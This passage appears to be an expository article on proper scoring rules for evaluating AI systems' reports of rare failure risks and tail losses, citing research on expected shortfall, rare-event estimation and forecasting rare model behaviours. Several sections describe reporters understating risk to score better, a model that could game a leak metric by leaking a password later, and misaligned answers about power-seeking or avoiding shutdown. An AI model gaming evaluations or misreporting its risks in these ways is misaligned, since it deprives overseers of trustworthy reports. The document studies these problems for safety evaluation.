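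A Murphy diagram plots each reporter's average penalty against t. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) introduced these diagrams for quantiles, expectiles and probabilities, and named them after Allan Murphy, who had drawn similar ones for yes-or-no events in the 1970s. If one reporter's curve is never above another's, that reporter does at least as well under every member of the class, and the evaluator needn't worry about which member to use. This isn't true of the curves for 12 and 50, since each is higher over a range where the other is at its minimum.

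It may be uncommon for one forecast to dominate another. Nolde and Ziegel note that this almost never happened in the data examples in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*. Ziegel and colleagues found a clearer ranking for daily returns on the S&P 500 and the German DAX index. A model that used prices from within each day tended to beat two that used only closing prices, across the class of scores. *A dynamic factor semiparametric model for VaR and expected shortfall* (2026) compared financial models under three scores. Models based on extreme value theory showed some improvement under two of them, but their performance was sensitive to the choice of score.

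*Evaluating Range Value at Risk Forecasts* (2019) lists three causes of such disagreements: wrong models, small samples, and reporters who each know something the other doesn't. If two reporters use their information correctly, and one knows everything the other knows and more, that reporter's expected penalty is no higher than the other's under any consistent score. Fissler and Pesenti (2022), in *Sensitivity Measures Based on Scoring Functions*, build on this result, but also give examples in which the ranking of separate pieces of information depends on the score. They favour using Murphy diagrams and scores that don't depend on the unit of measurement.

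An evaluator of AI systems should choose one score from the family and announce it before seeing any reports, because someone who chooses afterwards can sometimes decide which system wins. If the evaluator knows which levels of expected shortfall would change a deployment decision, it makes sense to choose a score that puts its weight on those levels.

### Other tail measures that a quantile makes scorable

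Expected shortfall is one of many ways to summarise a tail, and an evaluator might prefer one that gives the very worst losses extra weight. Wang and Wei (2020), in *Risk Functionals with Convex Level Sets*, show that a single quantile rarely helps with those. Among the spectral risk measures described earlier, only expected shortfall at the same level can be scored jointly with a given quantile. The result assumes a continuity condition, which excludes the plain mean. (The mean can be scored next to any quantile by adding up a separate penalty for each.)

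Fissler and Ziegel's theorem also covers any weighted average of finitely many expected shortfalls, provided that the reporter states the quantile at each level. An evaluator who wanted the average of the 95% and 99% expected shortfalls would ask for that average and the two quantiles.

*Elicitability and identifiability of tail risk measures* (Fissler, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to other measures of the tail, treating the worst 1 − a share of cases as a distribution in its own right. In the running example, this distribution gives 0 with probability 0.4, 10 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.2, and its mean, 24, is the expected shortfall. If the measure applied to the tail is elicitable by itself, and its score meets a monotonicity condition, then the result can be scored jointly with the quantile. This covers the expectile of the tail, which is not a spectral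 measure and so doesn't conflict with Wang and Wei's result. The measure applied to the tail must be elicitable, so no score can reward honest reports of the tail's standard deviation when the quantile is the only other number reported.

### Alternatives to the joint report

An evaluator may be able to avoid the problem by fixing a loss threshold in advance. Suppose the threshold is 5. The reporter states the probability that the loss exceeds 5 and the mean excess over 5, counting runs below the threshold as zero. In the running example, these are 0.03 and

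0.02 × 5 + 0.01 × 95 = 1.05.

The probability of a loss above 5 and the mean excess over 5 are both expectations, so each can be scored separately. The Brier score works for the probability. Squared error works for the mean excess if the losses have a finite variance. For losses with a heavier tail, the evaluator can use log x + z/x, where x is the reported mean excess and z is the observed excess. The average loss among runs that exceed 5 is the threshold plus the mean excess divided by the probability, or 5 + 1.05/0.03 = 40.

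The mean excess also gives an upper bound on the expected shortfall, because A(v) is never below it. An evaluator who knows that the mean excess over 5 is 1.05 can compute A(5) = 5 + 1.05/0.05 = 26, slightly above the true expected shortfall of 24. If the reporter states the mean excess at several thresholds, the evaluator can use the lowest bound. A badly chosen threshold gives a loose bound. For example, a threshold of 50 gives a bound of 60.

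Scoring against a fixed threshold seems the better default for many AI evaluations. The threshold can mark something people care about, such as damage that a backup can't undo, and the reporter doesn't have to choose a cutoff. The joint score is more useful when an existing rule uses expected shortfall, or when systems differ so much in scale that no single threshold suits them all. For instance, a threshold of 200 would make the agent in the example look perfectly safe.

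The evaluator can score an expectile without asking for a second number. The penalty is the squared error, weighted by τ when the loss exceeds the report and by 1 − τ when it doesn't. At the 95% level, this elicits the figure of about 16.3 from the previous section. But an expectile doesn't convert reliably into expected shortfall, because the right conversion depends on the shape of the tail, which is what the evaluator is trying to learn. In the running example, the 95% expected shortfall equals the expectile at a level of about 96.9%. For a standard normal distribution, Nolde and Ziegel match the 97.5% expected shortfall with an expectile at a level of 99.855%.

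Finally, the reporter could state the whole distribution F, and the evaluator could score it with a version of the continuous ranked probability score that concentrates on large losses:

∫ w(x) (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx.

The weight w(x) might be 1 for thresholds of 5 or more and 0 below. The weighted score is still a sum of Brier scores, so honesty remains optimal, although the score doesn't depend on how the reporter spreads probability among losses below 5. The weight has to apply to thresholds, not runs, because an evaluator who scored only the runs with large losses would reward reporters for exaggerating how likely large losses are.

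Suppose a reporter replaces the possible loss of 100 with another 10, and so reports a 97% chance of no loss and a 3% chance of losing 10. With this weighting, the expected penalty is 1.0365 for the honest distribution and 1.0455 for the false one, a difference of less than 1%. The same false belief implies an expected shortfall of 6, and the joint score gives (0, 6) an expected penalty of 5.79, compared with 4.18 for the honest pair. This gap is much larger, but the joint score also varies much more from run to run. The expected difference between the honest and false reports' penalties is about 5% of the standard deviation of that difference under the weighted score, and about 6% under the joint score. With either score, an evaluator would need hundreds of runs to tell the two reporters apart, because almost all the evidence against the false report comes from a loss that happens about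 once in a hundred runs.

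## Scoring the reported probability of a rare failure

A failure probability is a mean, so an evaluator who asks only for that probability avoids the problem with expected shortfall. But when failures are rare, a badly wrong report may barely worsen the reporter's expected score.

### Brier and logarithmic penalties near zero

Suppose an agent fails on one run in a thousand, and the reporter states 0.0001 instead of 0.001. Under the Brier score, the excess score of this report is

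(0.0001 − 0.001)² = 8.1 × 10⁻⁷.

Under the logarithmic score, the excess for a report p when the true probability is r is

r log(r/p) + (1 − r) log((1 − r)/(1 − p)),

which comes to 0.0023 − 0.0009 = 0.0014 nats (a nat is the unit that natural logarithms give).

The two numbers are on different scales, and an evaluator can multiply either score by a positive constant without rewarding dishonesty. The scores can be compared fairly if each is scaled so that a failure after an honest report costs the reporter $1 million. Understating the risk tenfold then has an expected cost per run of 81 cents under the Brier score and about $203 under the logarithmic score.

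| Report, when the truth is 0.001 | Brier excess | Logarithmic excess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | infinite |
| 0.0001 | 8.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0014 |
| 0.002 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0003 |
| 0.01 | 8.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0067 |

If a failure has a probability of 0.001, reports of 0 and 0.002 get the same expected Brier score, because both are 0.001 away from the truth. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, point out that a report of zero gets a better expected score than any report above twice the true probability. *The problem with the Brier score* gives the example of an event with probability 1/10, for which a forecast of 0 beats a forecast of 1/4, and concludes that the Brier score can't be trusted to choose between two forecasts. That seems too strong, because which forecast is better depends on how high a risk must be before someone takes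 precautions. If they act at a 5% risk, the forecast of 0 would lead them to skip precautions they should take. If they act only at 20%, the forecast of 1/4 would lead them to take precautions they don't need.

Near zero, the logarithmic score penalizes overstating a probability more than understating it by the same factor, despite its reputation for punishing overconfidence. If the true probability is 0.001, stating 0.01 adds almost five times as much to the expected penalty as stating 0.0001. A reporter would have to understate the risk by a factor of about 2,300 to add as much as overstating it tenfold.

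Infinite penalties are awkward for software, so a programmer may put a floor under the probability that the report gave to the actual outcome. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast events, shows that a floor of 0.001 removes the incentive to be honest. If the true probability of failure is 0.001, an honest report has an expected penalty of 0.0069 from failures and 0.0010 from harmless runs. A report of zero has the same expected penalty from failures and none from harmless runs. Zero is the best report for any true probability below about 0.0027. The evaluator can avoid this by raising any report below 0.001 to 0.001 before computing either penalty. Lying then gains nothing, although the score no longer distinguishes between reports below the floor.

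Mistakes in recording failures also matter more when the true probability of failure is near zero. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows that, with such mistakes, a report further from zero can score better than the true probability. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless run in a thousand, an agent with a true failure rate of 0.001 appears to fail about twice as often as it does, and a report of about 0.002 gets the best expected score under any strictly proper scoring rule.

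Changing the scoring rule does not add evidence about the failure rate. When two reporters each state one fixed probability for all runs, the comparison depends only on the number of failures. Over 10,000 runs, a report of 0.001 beats a report of 0.0001 under the Brier score if there are at least six failures, and under the logarithmic score if there are at least four. If the true probability is 0.001, the lower report wins by luck about 7% of the time under Brier and 1% under log. If the true probability is 0.0001, the higher report wins about 0.06% of the time under Brier and 1.9% under log.

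Serafini and colleagues recommend naming a winner only when a confidence interval for the difference in scores excludes zero. They compared a forecast of 0.001 with one a third as large over 10,000 cases, and neither score established a winner if the event occurred between 2 and 12 times. When 0.001 is correct, the count falls in that range almost four times in five.

### How a weight function determines the score

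The Brier and logarithmic scores belong to one large family. Write L₁(p) for the penalty when the failure happens and L₀(p) for the penalty when it doesn't. If the true probability is r, the slope of the expected penalty is

r L₁′(p) + (1 − r) L₀′(p).

For honesty to be optimal, this slope has to be zero at p = r, whatever r is. That requires

−L₁′(p) / (1 − p) = L₀′(p) / p.

Call the common value w(p). The slope is then (p − r) w(p), so as long as w is positive, the expected penalty falls until the report reaches r and rises after that. Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Composite Binary Losses*, who credit the result to Shuford and colleagues, show that every differentiable proper score for a probability has such a weight function. In the other direction, an evaluator can choose any suitable weight and recover the penalties from it:

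L₁(p) = ∫ (1 − c) w(c) dc, from p to 1,

L₀(p) = ∫ c w(c) dc, from 0 to p.

The excess score is the integral of |c − r| w(c) over all c between the reported probability and the true probability r. The weight w(c) determines how heavily errors are penalized at each point on the probability scale. The Brier score has a weight of 2 everywhere. The logarithmic score has a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)), which is 4 at c = 0.5 and about 1,000 at c = 0.001.

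Each c can be read as a decision threshold, much as in the Murphy diagrams for expected shortfall. An evaluator with threshold c halts a deployment when the reported failure probability is at least c. Halting a deployment that would have been harmless incurs a loss of c, and allowing one that fails incurs a loss of 1 − c. Halting is therefore right when the true probability r exceeds c, and the wrong decision has an expected loss |c − r| higher than the right one. A threshold of 0.001 suits someone for whom a failure is 999 times as bad as a needless halt. If most of the decisions that depend on the report have thresholds this low, the Brier score gives too much weight to higher thresholds, because it weights all thresholds equally.

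The same flat weight can hide skill on rare events when an evaluator averages them with common ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives an example with 50 questions that have a base rate of 50% and 50 that have a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but only knows the base rate for the others has an average Brier score of about 0.125. Another forecaster, with no skill on the rare events, lowers the score on the 50% questions from 0.25 to 0.15 and gets a better average of about 0.1. An evaluator interested in rare failures should report scores for rare and common events separately, using groups fixed before the outcomes are known.

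Weights also affect how much work a reporter puts in. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2021) models an expert who can pay for extra flips of a coin before stating its bias. The expert reports its belief truthfully under every proper score, but the number of flips the expert buys depends on the curvature of the expected reward, which plays the role of w. The paper's best rule assumes that all biases from 0 to 1 are equally likely, so it isn't designed for rare failures. But the link between weight and effort also applies to safety testing, because a score with little weight near 0.001 gives a developer little reason to run more tests to find out whether the risk is 0.0001 or 0.002.

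### The Shifted-Power Bregman loss

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, designed a loss for comparing methods that estimate probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Some of those methods return exactly zero, which the Brier score barely notices and the logarithmic score can't handle. Their Shifted-Power Bregman loss uses the weight

w(t) = (t + ε)^(−α),

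where ε is a very small positive number. For a true probability r and an estimate p, the loss is the excess score that this weight produces, the integral of |t − r| w(t) between r and p. ("Bregman" refers to a general class of distance-like measures that includes all such excess scores.)

The exponent α controls how quickly the weight grows as the probability approaches zero, and therefore whether overestimating or underestimating the risk gives the larger loss. The table shows the loss for a tenfold error in each direction, in units of r^(2−α), with ε = 0.

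| α | Stating a tenth of the truth | Stating ten times the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (squared error) | 0.405 | 40.5 |
| 1 (close to logarithmic for small r) | 1.40 | 6.70 |
| 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| 2 (Itakura–Saito) | 6.70 | 1.40 |

Parulekar and Liu prove that, for errors of every size, understatement incurs a larger loss than overstatement when α is above 1.5, and a smaller one when α is below it. With α = 0 the loss is half the squared error. With α = 2 it is the Itakura–Saito loss, r/p − log(r/p) − 1, which earlier work on the same problem had used. Parulekar and Liu suggest values of α from 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risk. At α = 4, the loss for reporting a tenth of the true probability is about 1,750 times the loss for reporting ten times the true probability.

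The Itakura–Saito loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, and the shift ε makes it finite. One rule of thumb is to set ε to a hundredth of the smallest true probability, divided by the largest error factor of interest. For a true probability of 0.001 and errors of up to tenfold, this gives ε = 10⁻⁶. At α = 2, an estimate of zero then has a loss of about 993, compared with 6.6 for an estimate of 0.0001. The loss for a zero estimate depends mostly on ε and would be about ten times as large if ε were ten times smaller.

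For a given relative error, the loss scales with r^(2−α), so a few events could dominate an average over many just because of their scale. Parulekar and Liu remove this dependence on r by multiplying each event's loss by r^(α−2). They can also add a "rarity premium", a further factor of r^(−γ), which gives an event ten times rarer 10^γ times the weight.

They argue that these extra weights create no incentive to misreport, because they are positive and don't depend on the estimate. This is true for a reporter that knows r, but one that is unsure of r does best to report an average of the possible values, with each counted in proportion to its extra weight. Suppose it thinks 0.001 and 0.0001 are equally likely, so its honest answer is 0.00055. With α = 1.5 and no premium, its best report is 0.00032. With α = 2 and γ = 1, it is 0.00018. The rarity premium, which is meant to emphasise the rarest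 events, rewards an unsure reporter for understating the risk. With α = 2 and γ = 0, the extra weight is 1 for every event, and the honest answer is again the best report.

The loss also compares an estimate with the true probability, which can't be determined from whether a single run fails. The paper's benchmark used true values calculated from about four billion random inputs per distribution, which still leaves an error of roughly 48% at a probability of 10⁻⁹. Changing α was enough to change which of the two leading estimation methods ranked first on that benchmark.

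An evaluator who observes only outcomes can still use the weight (t + ε)^(−α) by putting it into the formulas for L₁ and L₀. The result is an ordinary strictly proper score with the same asymmetry, but its penalties are very uneven. With α = 2 and ε = 10⁻⁶, an honest report of 0.001 receives a penalty of about 991 if the failure happens and 5.9 if it doesn't. The factors r^(α−2) and r^(−γ) have no outcome-based equivalent because they require the true probability.

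### Scoring only the disasters

People often check risk reports only after something has gone wrong. In 2011 Italian prosecutors put a group of seismologists on trial for failing to warn the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. A court sentenced six scientists to six years in prison in 2012, but they were acquitted on appeal by 2015. The estimated probability of a strong earthquake in the area, calculated in the days before, was on the order of 0.001 according to Serafini and colleagues, and one earthquake can't show that such an estimate was wrong.

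*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) is named for the problem that always predicting disaster becomes a worthwhile strategy if only disasters count. For example, suppose an AI system reports a probability p that a run will fail, and the evaluator scores only the runs that failed. The Brier penalty is then always (1 − p)², so the system's best report is a 100% chance of failure.

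The problem also affects forecasts of an outcome's size. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a part that a forecaster could know and a larger random part. A "perfect" forecaster predicted the knowable part, and an "extremist" added 2.5 to every such prediction. Over all cases, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the perfect forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. On the largest 5% of outcomes, however, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.61 against 2.12, because the random part was large in most of these cases. When the outcome is 3, the perfect forecast is only 1 on average, which looks like poor forecasting even though the forecaster used everything that could be known.

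Asking for a whole distribution doesn't help by itself. If an evaluator multiplies a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome, the best report is the true distribution multiplied by that weight and rescaled. In the running example, if the evaluator scores only harmful runs, the best report gives a loss of 10 probability 2/3, a loss of 100 probability 1/3, and a harmless run probability 0.

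The fix is to score every run and build the emphasis on severe losses into the score. The threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score and the censored likelihood score both do this. The latter is minus the logarithm of the probability that the report gave to the actual loss, if that loss is above a chosen threshold. Otherwise, it is minus the logarithm of the total probability that the report gave to losses at or below the threshold. With a threshold of 5, if only harmful runs are scored, a reporter who triples both honest probabilities of harm, to 0.06 and 0.03, lowers the expected penalty from 0.124 to 0.091. If all runs are scored, the same exaggeration raises the expected penalty from 0.154 to 0.183.

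Weighted scores are not necessarily better at detecting a bad forecast. In simulations that compared a normal distribution with a heavier-tailed one, Lerch and colleagues found that a test using the ordinary logarithmic score was often more powerful in the far tail than tests using weighted scores. Weighting is worthwhile when evaluators care more about errors in the tail, but they shouldn't expect it to make up for a shortage of extreme cases.

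*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) warns that sorting forecasts by outcome is enough to bias an evaluation. An evaluator can safely sort them by the reported probability instead, for example by looking separately at all runs with a stated risk above 1%, as long as runs without a failure are included.

Scoring reporters against one another can distort reports in the opposite direction. Earthquake researchers have used a "parimutuel gambling" score, in which forecasters share a pot according to the probability each gave to what happened. Serafini and colleagues show that it rewards honesty only when there are two forecasters and each wants to beat the other. If the true probability is 0.001 and a rival states 0.004, a forecaster who wants the largest expected payout should state zero.

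### Agents that restate their chances at each step

An agent learns about its prospects as it works. It might start a task with a 0.1% chance of deleting the wrong files, then raise that to 5% when it finds two folders with the same name. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, propose the Trajectory Proper Score for agents that give a new estimate at every step. At step t the agent states F_t, the probability that the task will eventually succeed. Once the outcome Y is known, the evaluator applies a strictly proper score S to every one of these reports and computes

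w₁ S(F₁, Y) + w₂ S(F₂, Y) + … + w_T S(F_T, Y).

The weights are positive numbers that the evaluator fixes in advance. By default they decline in equal steps, so in a three-step task they are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Each term's expected penalty is lowest when F_t equals the chance of success given everything the agent has seen so far, so reporting honestly at every step is the unique optimum. Thirty reports on one long run don't provide thirty times the evidence of a single report, because they are all scored against the same outcome.

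AUROC and binned calibration error are more common but less strict measures. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen successful run received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failed one. It depends only on the ranking, so an agent could divide every stated failure probability by ten and keep the same AUROC. Binned calibration error groups runs with similar stated probabilities of success and compares each group's average with its actual success rate. Suppose half of all tasks have a 20% chance of success and half have an 80% chance. An agent that always reports 50% has no calibration error, and neither does one that correctly reports 20% or 80% for each task. Their Brier scores differ, at 0.25 for the first agent and 0.16 for the second.

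Evaluators sometimes average the reports from a run and score the average, which can reward exaggeration. Suppose the true chance of success is 50% at the first step and then moves to 70% or 30%. Honest reports average 60% or 40%. If the agent exaggerates its second report to 90% or 10%, the average is 70% or 30%, which matches the true chance and gets a better expected Brier score. Scoring only the last report avoids this, but then the agent has no incentive to report honestly earlier, when a warning would be most useful.

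Raghu and colleagues tested the difference on 201 runs of Tau2-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks, using the model Gemma 4 31B. The model's stated confidence clustered near 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00. Rescaling these numbers to fit observed success rates changed AUROC by only 0.010 but improved the logarithmic trajectory score by 5.67 nats. Even the rescaled numbers scored only 0.008 nats better than a constant report of the average success rate. The size of the improvement from rescaling depends heavily on how the software scores reports of 1.00 that turn out wrong, but the original numbers were clearly unusable as probabilities.

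Some runs reach a step limit before their outcome is known. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, Raghu and colleagues had 163 completed runs and 145 that hit the limit, after setting aside 192 that ended in malformed output. The runs that hit the limit averaged 30 steps, compared with about 10 for the others, so dropping them would have removed many of the harder tasks. An exact correction requires the probability that each interrupted run would have succeeded, which an evaluator can estimate by continuing the run many times from the point where it stopped. Counting interrupted runs as failures is simpler, but it rewards the agent for reporting the probability of succeeding within the limit instead. An evaluator who wants that probability should ask for it from the start.

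Neither approach works when a safety monitor stops a run because it looks likely to fail. The exact correction assumes that the decision to stop carries no information about the outcome beyond the record of the run, but a monitor may be acting on signs that are not in the record.

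## Failures too rare to appear in the test data

The scores described so far can separate good reports from bad ones only if some failures appear in the test data. If an agent fails once in a million runs, an evaluator who watches 10,000 runs has a 99% chance of seeing no failures. If the agent fails ten times as often, the chance of seeing none is still 90%. For some features of the far tail, no score rewards honest reports. For the others, the evaluator has to replace the missing failures with an assumption and score reports against that.

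### The worst possible loss

Evaluators who worry about disasters might simply ask for the largest loss an agent could ever cause. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that this quantity is not elicitable. It belongs to a class they call max-functionals. The value of a max-functional T for a mixture is always the larger of the two separate values:

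T(λF + (1 − λ)G) = max(T(F), T(G)) for every λ between 0 and 1.

The worst possible loss has this property because any chance of the worse distribution, however small, makes that distribution's worst loss possible. The tail index is similar. If the chance of a loss above x shrinks roughly like x^(−k) for large x, the tail index is k, and a smaller k means a heavier tail. A mixture of two distributions has the heavier of their tails, so its index is the smaller of the two. The same arguments therefore apply with the direction reversed.

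Max-functionals pass the mixture test that expected shortfall fails. If two distributions have the same worst possible loss, so does every mixture of them. Brehmer and Strokorb therefore needed another argument, and it is a short one. Let G be the loss distribution of the agent in the running example, whose worst loss is 100, and let F be the version whose worst loss is 10,000. Suppose a strictly consistent score exists. Write D(λ) for the expected penalty of reporting 10,000 minus that of reporting 100, when losses come from F with probability λ and from G otherwise. Expected penalties under a mixture are weighted averages, so

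D(λ) = λ D(1) + (1 − λ) D(0).

D(1) is negative because 10,000 is the right answer under F, and D(0) is positive because 100 is the right answer under G. D is a straight line in λ, so it crosses zero somewhere between 0 and 1, and for any λ below that point the report of 100 has the lower expected penalty. But the honest answer is 10,000 for every λ above zero, which contradicts the assumption. So a reporter with a slight suspicion of a much worse disaster would have a lower expected penalty if it left that disaster out of its report.

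Expected shortfall can be elicited together with a second number, but no finite list of companion numbers makes a max-functional elicitable. Brehmer and Strokorb prove this for lists of quantities that are each elicitable alone and that change continuously with the mixing weight, as means and expectiles do. If two distributions agree on every quantity in the list except one, mixing them in different proportions moves that quantity through every value in between and leaves the others unchanged. The max-functional has the same value for all of these mixtures, so it can't depend on the quantity that moved. Repeating the argument for each quantity shows that the max-functional doesn't depend on any of them, at least away from the edges of the range. (One version of the theorem makes an exception when the max-functional has a highest possible value that some distribution attains.) Brehmer and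 Strokorb think a longer proof could drop the requirement that each quantity be elicitable alone.

Elicitation complexity is the number of quantities a reporter has to state. It is two for expected shortfall at a fixed level and infinite for the worst possible loss. Expected shortfall is easier to elicit because it changes gradually. If λ is 0.001 in the example, the 95% expected shortfall rises from 24 to 25.98, while the worst possible loss jumps from 100 to 10,000.

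### Whole distributions with different far tails

An evaluator could instead ask the AI system to report its whole distribution over losses, score that report with a proper scoring rule, and read the worst loss off it. Honesty would then be optimal, but the reward for reporting the far tail accurately could be arbitrarily small.

Write S(P, Q) for the expected penalty of reporting P when losses follow Q. Suppose that losses follow G and the reporter states the mixture M = λF + (1 − λ)G. Splitting the expected penalty under M into its two parts gives

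(1 − λ) S(M, G) = S(M, M) − λ S(M, F).

Under a proper rule, M is the best report when losses follow M, so S(M, M) is at most S(G, M). Likewise, S(M, F) is at least S(F, F). Substituting both and rearranging gives

S(M, G) − S(G, G) ≤ λ/(1 − λ) × [S(G, F) − S(F, F)].

The left side is the excess score of the false report. The bracket doesn't depend on λ, so this excess goes to zero as λ shrinks, even though M's worst possible loss stays equal to F's.

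For the two distributions in the example, the bracket is 0.99 under the continuous ranked probability score. With λ = 0.001, the false report gives a loss of 10,000 a probability of 1 in 100,000. The bound on its excess score is 0.00099, and the actual excess is about a thousand times smaller. For comparison, the honest report has an expected penalty of 1.18. Weighting the score towards large losses doesn't solve the problem, because the bound holds for every proper rule whose expected penalties are finite.

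The logarithmic score does not always meet this condition. If a loss of 10,000 is possible and the reporter gives it no probability, the expected penalty is infinite. But if the loss has a probability of 1 in 100,000, the evaluator would wait 100,000 runs on average to see it, and until then a report that left it out would score slightly better than one that included it.

Brehmer and Strokorb point out that people seldom want a tail index for its own sake and instead use it to extrapolate to a high quantile or an expected shortfall, for which suitable scores exist. So an evaluator should ask about a fixed level or a fixed loss threshold and leave the worst conceivable case out of the scored report.

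### Scoring against an estimate

Even with a sensible question, the evaluator may have no failures to score the answer against. One way round this is to estimate the failure probability by other means and use the estimate, r̂, in place of the observed outcome. With L₁(p) and L₀(p) again standing for the penalties when a failure does and doesn't happen, the penalty becomes

r̂ L₁(p) + (1 − r̂) L₀(p).

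This is linear in r̂, so if the estimate is right on average, the expected penalty is the same as with real outcomes, and honest reporting still minimizes it under any proper score. If the estimate is biased, the reporter minimizes its expected penalty by predicting the biased figure, as with a judge that wrongly flags harmless runs.

Estimates like these take work, so the evaluator might make them for only a random sample of tasks, drawn after the reports are in.

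### Extending a line through the riskiest test inputs

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from near misses. They give each query an elicitation probability, the chance that the model's response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that the model refuses 9,999 times in 10,000 has an elicitation probability of 0.0001, which is informative even if the evaluator never sees the one bad response. They then convert each probability p to a score,

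ψ = −log(−log p),

which is higher for riskier queries. Their key assumption is that, for high scores, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is a straight line, aψ + b. Extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in big samples, gives some reason to expect this. It says that the upper tails of most standard distributions approach one of three shapes, and the straight line corresponds to the shape named after the statistician Emil Gumbel.

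They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set. They then expect one query in n to score above −(log n + b)/a, and they convert that score back to a probability. The straight line implies that −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is 10⁻² for 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ for 100,000.

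Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast results for larger sets, mostly of 10,000 to 90,000. They ran the tests on two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions. In most tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, or of a key word in it, because a single pass through the model gives that probability exactly. They compared the Gumbel-tail method with a simpler one that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The table shows the average size of the error in orders of magnitude. The last two rows are based on 1,000 test queries.

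| Forecast | Gumbel-tail | Normal fit to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one bad response | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Still, 72% of forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. If the average error and the 72% figure come from the same set of forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method understated the highest probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the normal fit.

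The same method worked on non-adversarial inputs. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 system prompts, a developer's standing instructions to a model, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average. A developer would most need a forecast when no test prompt had pushed that probability above one half. In those cases, the error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the normal fit.

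The forecasts cover failures that were not observed in testing, so they rely on two assumptions. The first is that the trend line continues beyond the test data, and the second is that deployment brings more of the same kinds of query. Jones and colleagues checked the first over at most three orders of magnitude. They did not test the second, which would be false if an attacker adapted to the model.

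### Where the extrapolation goes wrong

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out where the errors of this method come from. For large test sets, the forecast of the highest deployment score minus the actual one is approximately

rank term + curvature term − occupancy term.

The rank term is noise from fitting a line to a few random scores. Its distribution is the same for every model apart from scale, and with ten scores it makes forecasts slightly too high on average. The curvature term arises when the tail isn't straight. The forecast is too low if scores rise faster than the line as queries get rarer, and too high if they rise more slowly. The occupancy term arises when deployment includes a rare, dangerous kind of input that the test set happens to lack. The line then describes only the ordinary inputs, so the forecast is too low, possibly by a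 lot.

Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast understated the worst case for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, picked to show a large error, it was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues found overstatement more common, perhaps because their queries for each substance all came from one generator and so were more alike. Evaluators of a public chatbot should expect a result closer to the one from WildChat.

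No forecaster can predict the scores of rare inputs from common ones if the two are unrelated, so Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small "fit" set and a large "deployment" set. They forecast the highest deployment scores from the fit set and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error. A model could reduce this error by becoming more dangerous in a predictable way. In a run without safeguards, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of the failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Their main method prevents this by using each score's training signal only when it would lower that score.

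The first test of the method was a game in which a small language model had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks optimised against the model, so a fit set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training with the method cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. Ordinary safety training, which lowered the leak probabilities, cut the error by a factor of less than 6, although it reduced the worst leak probability by about as much as the new method did. In the second test, an agent crossed a grid with occasional traps. The method cut the error by a factor of 14, no better than the factor of 15 from training the agent to do the task well. The method did better only after both received a further statistical correction, which brought its factor to 52 and that of task training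 to 26.

When Schwarzer and Niekum tried to change the model as little as possible, the improvements were smaller, at 4.4 in a version of the password game and 3.2 on the WildChat prompts. The forecast improved for 33 of 40 held-out sets of those prompts. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters.

Training also needs deployment-sized sets of scored inputs, which an evaluator may not have. It assumes that future inputs resemble the kinds in those sets, so a new kind of attack would still come as a surprise. The model might also learn to score well without becoming safer, for instance by leaking the password later in its reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in 8,064 longer replies per model. The original 4-billion-parameter model leaked the password in 388, and the trained version in none.

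### Making failures common, then correcting for it

A more direct method is importance sampling, in which the evaluator samples from an altered distribution q, where failures are common, instead of the real distribution p. Each failure x then counts as only p(x)/q(x) of a failure. Suppose one real input in a million contains a phrase that makes the system fail, and the evaluator samples from a distribution in which one in ten does. Each failure counts as 0.00001 of a failure. About 100 of 1,000 samples fail, so the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.00001/1,000, or one in a million.

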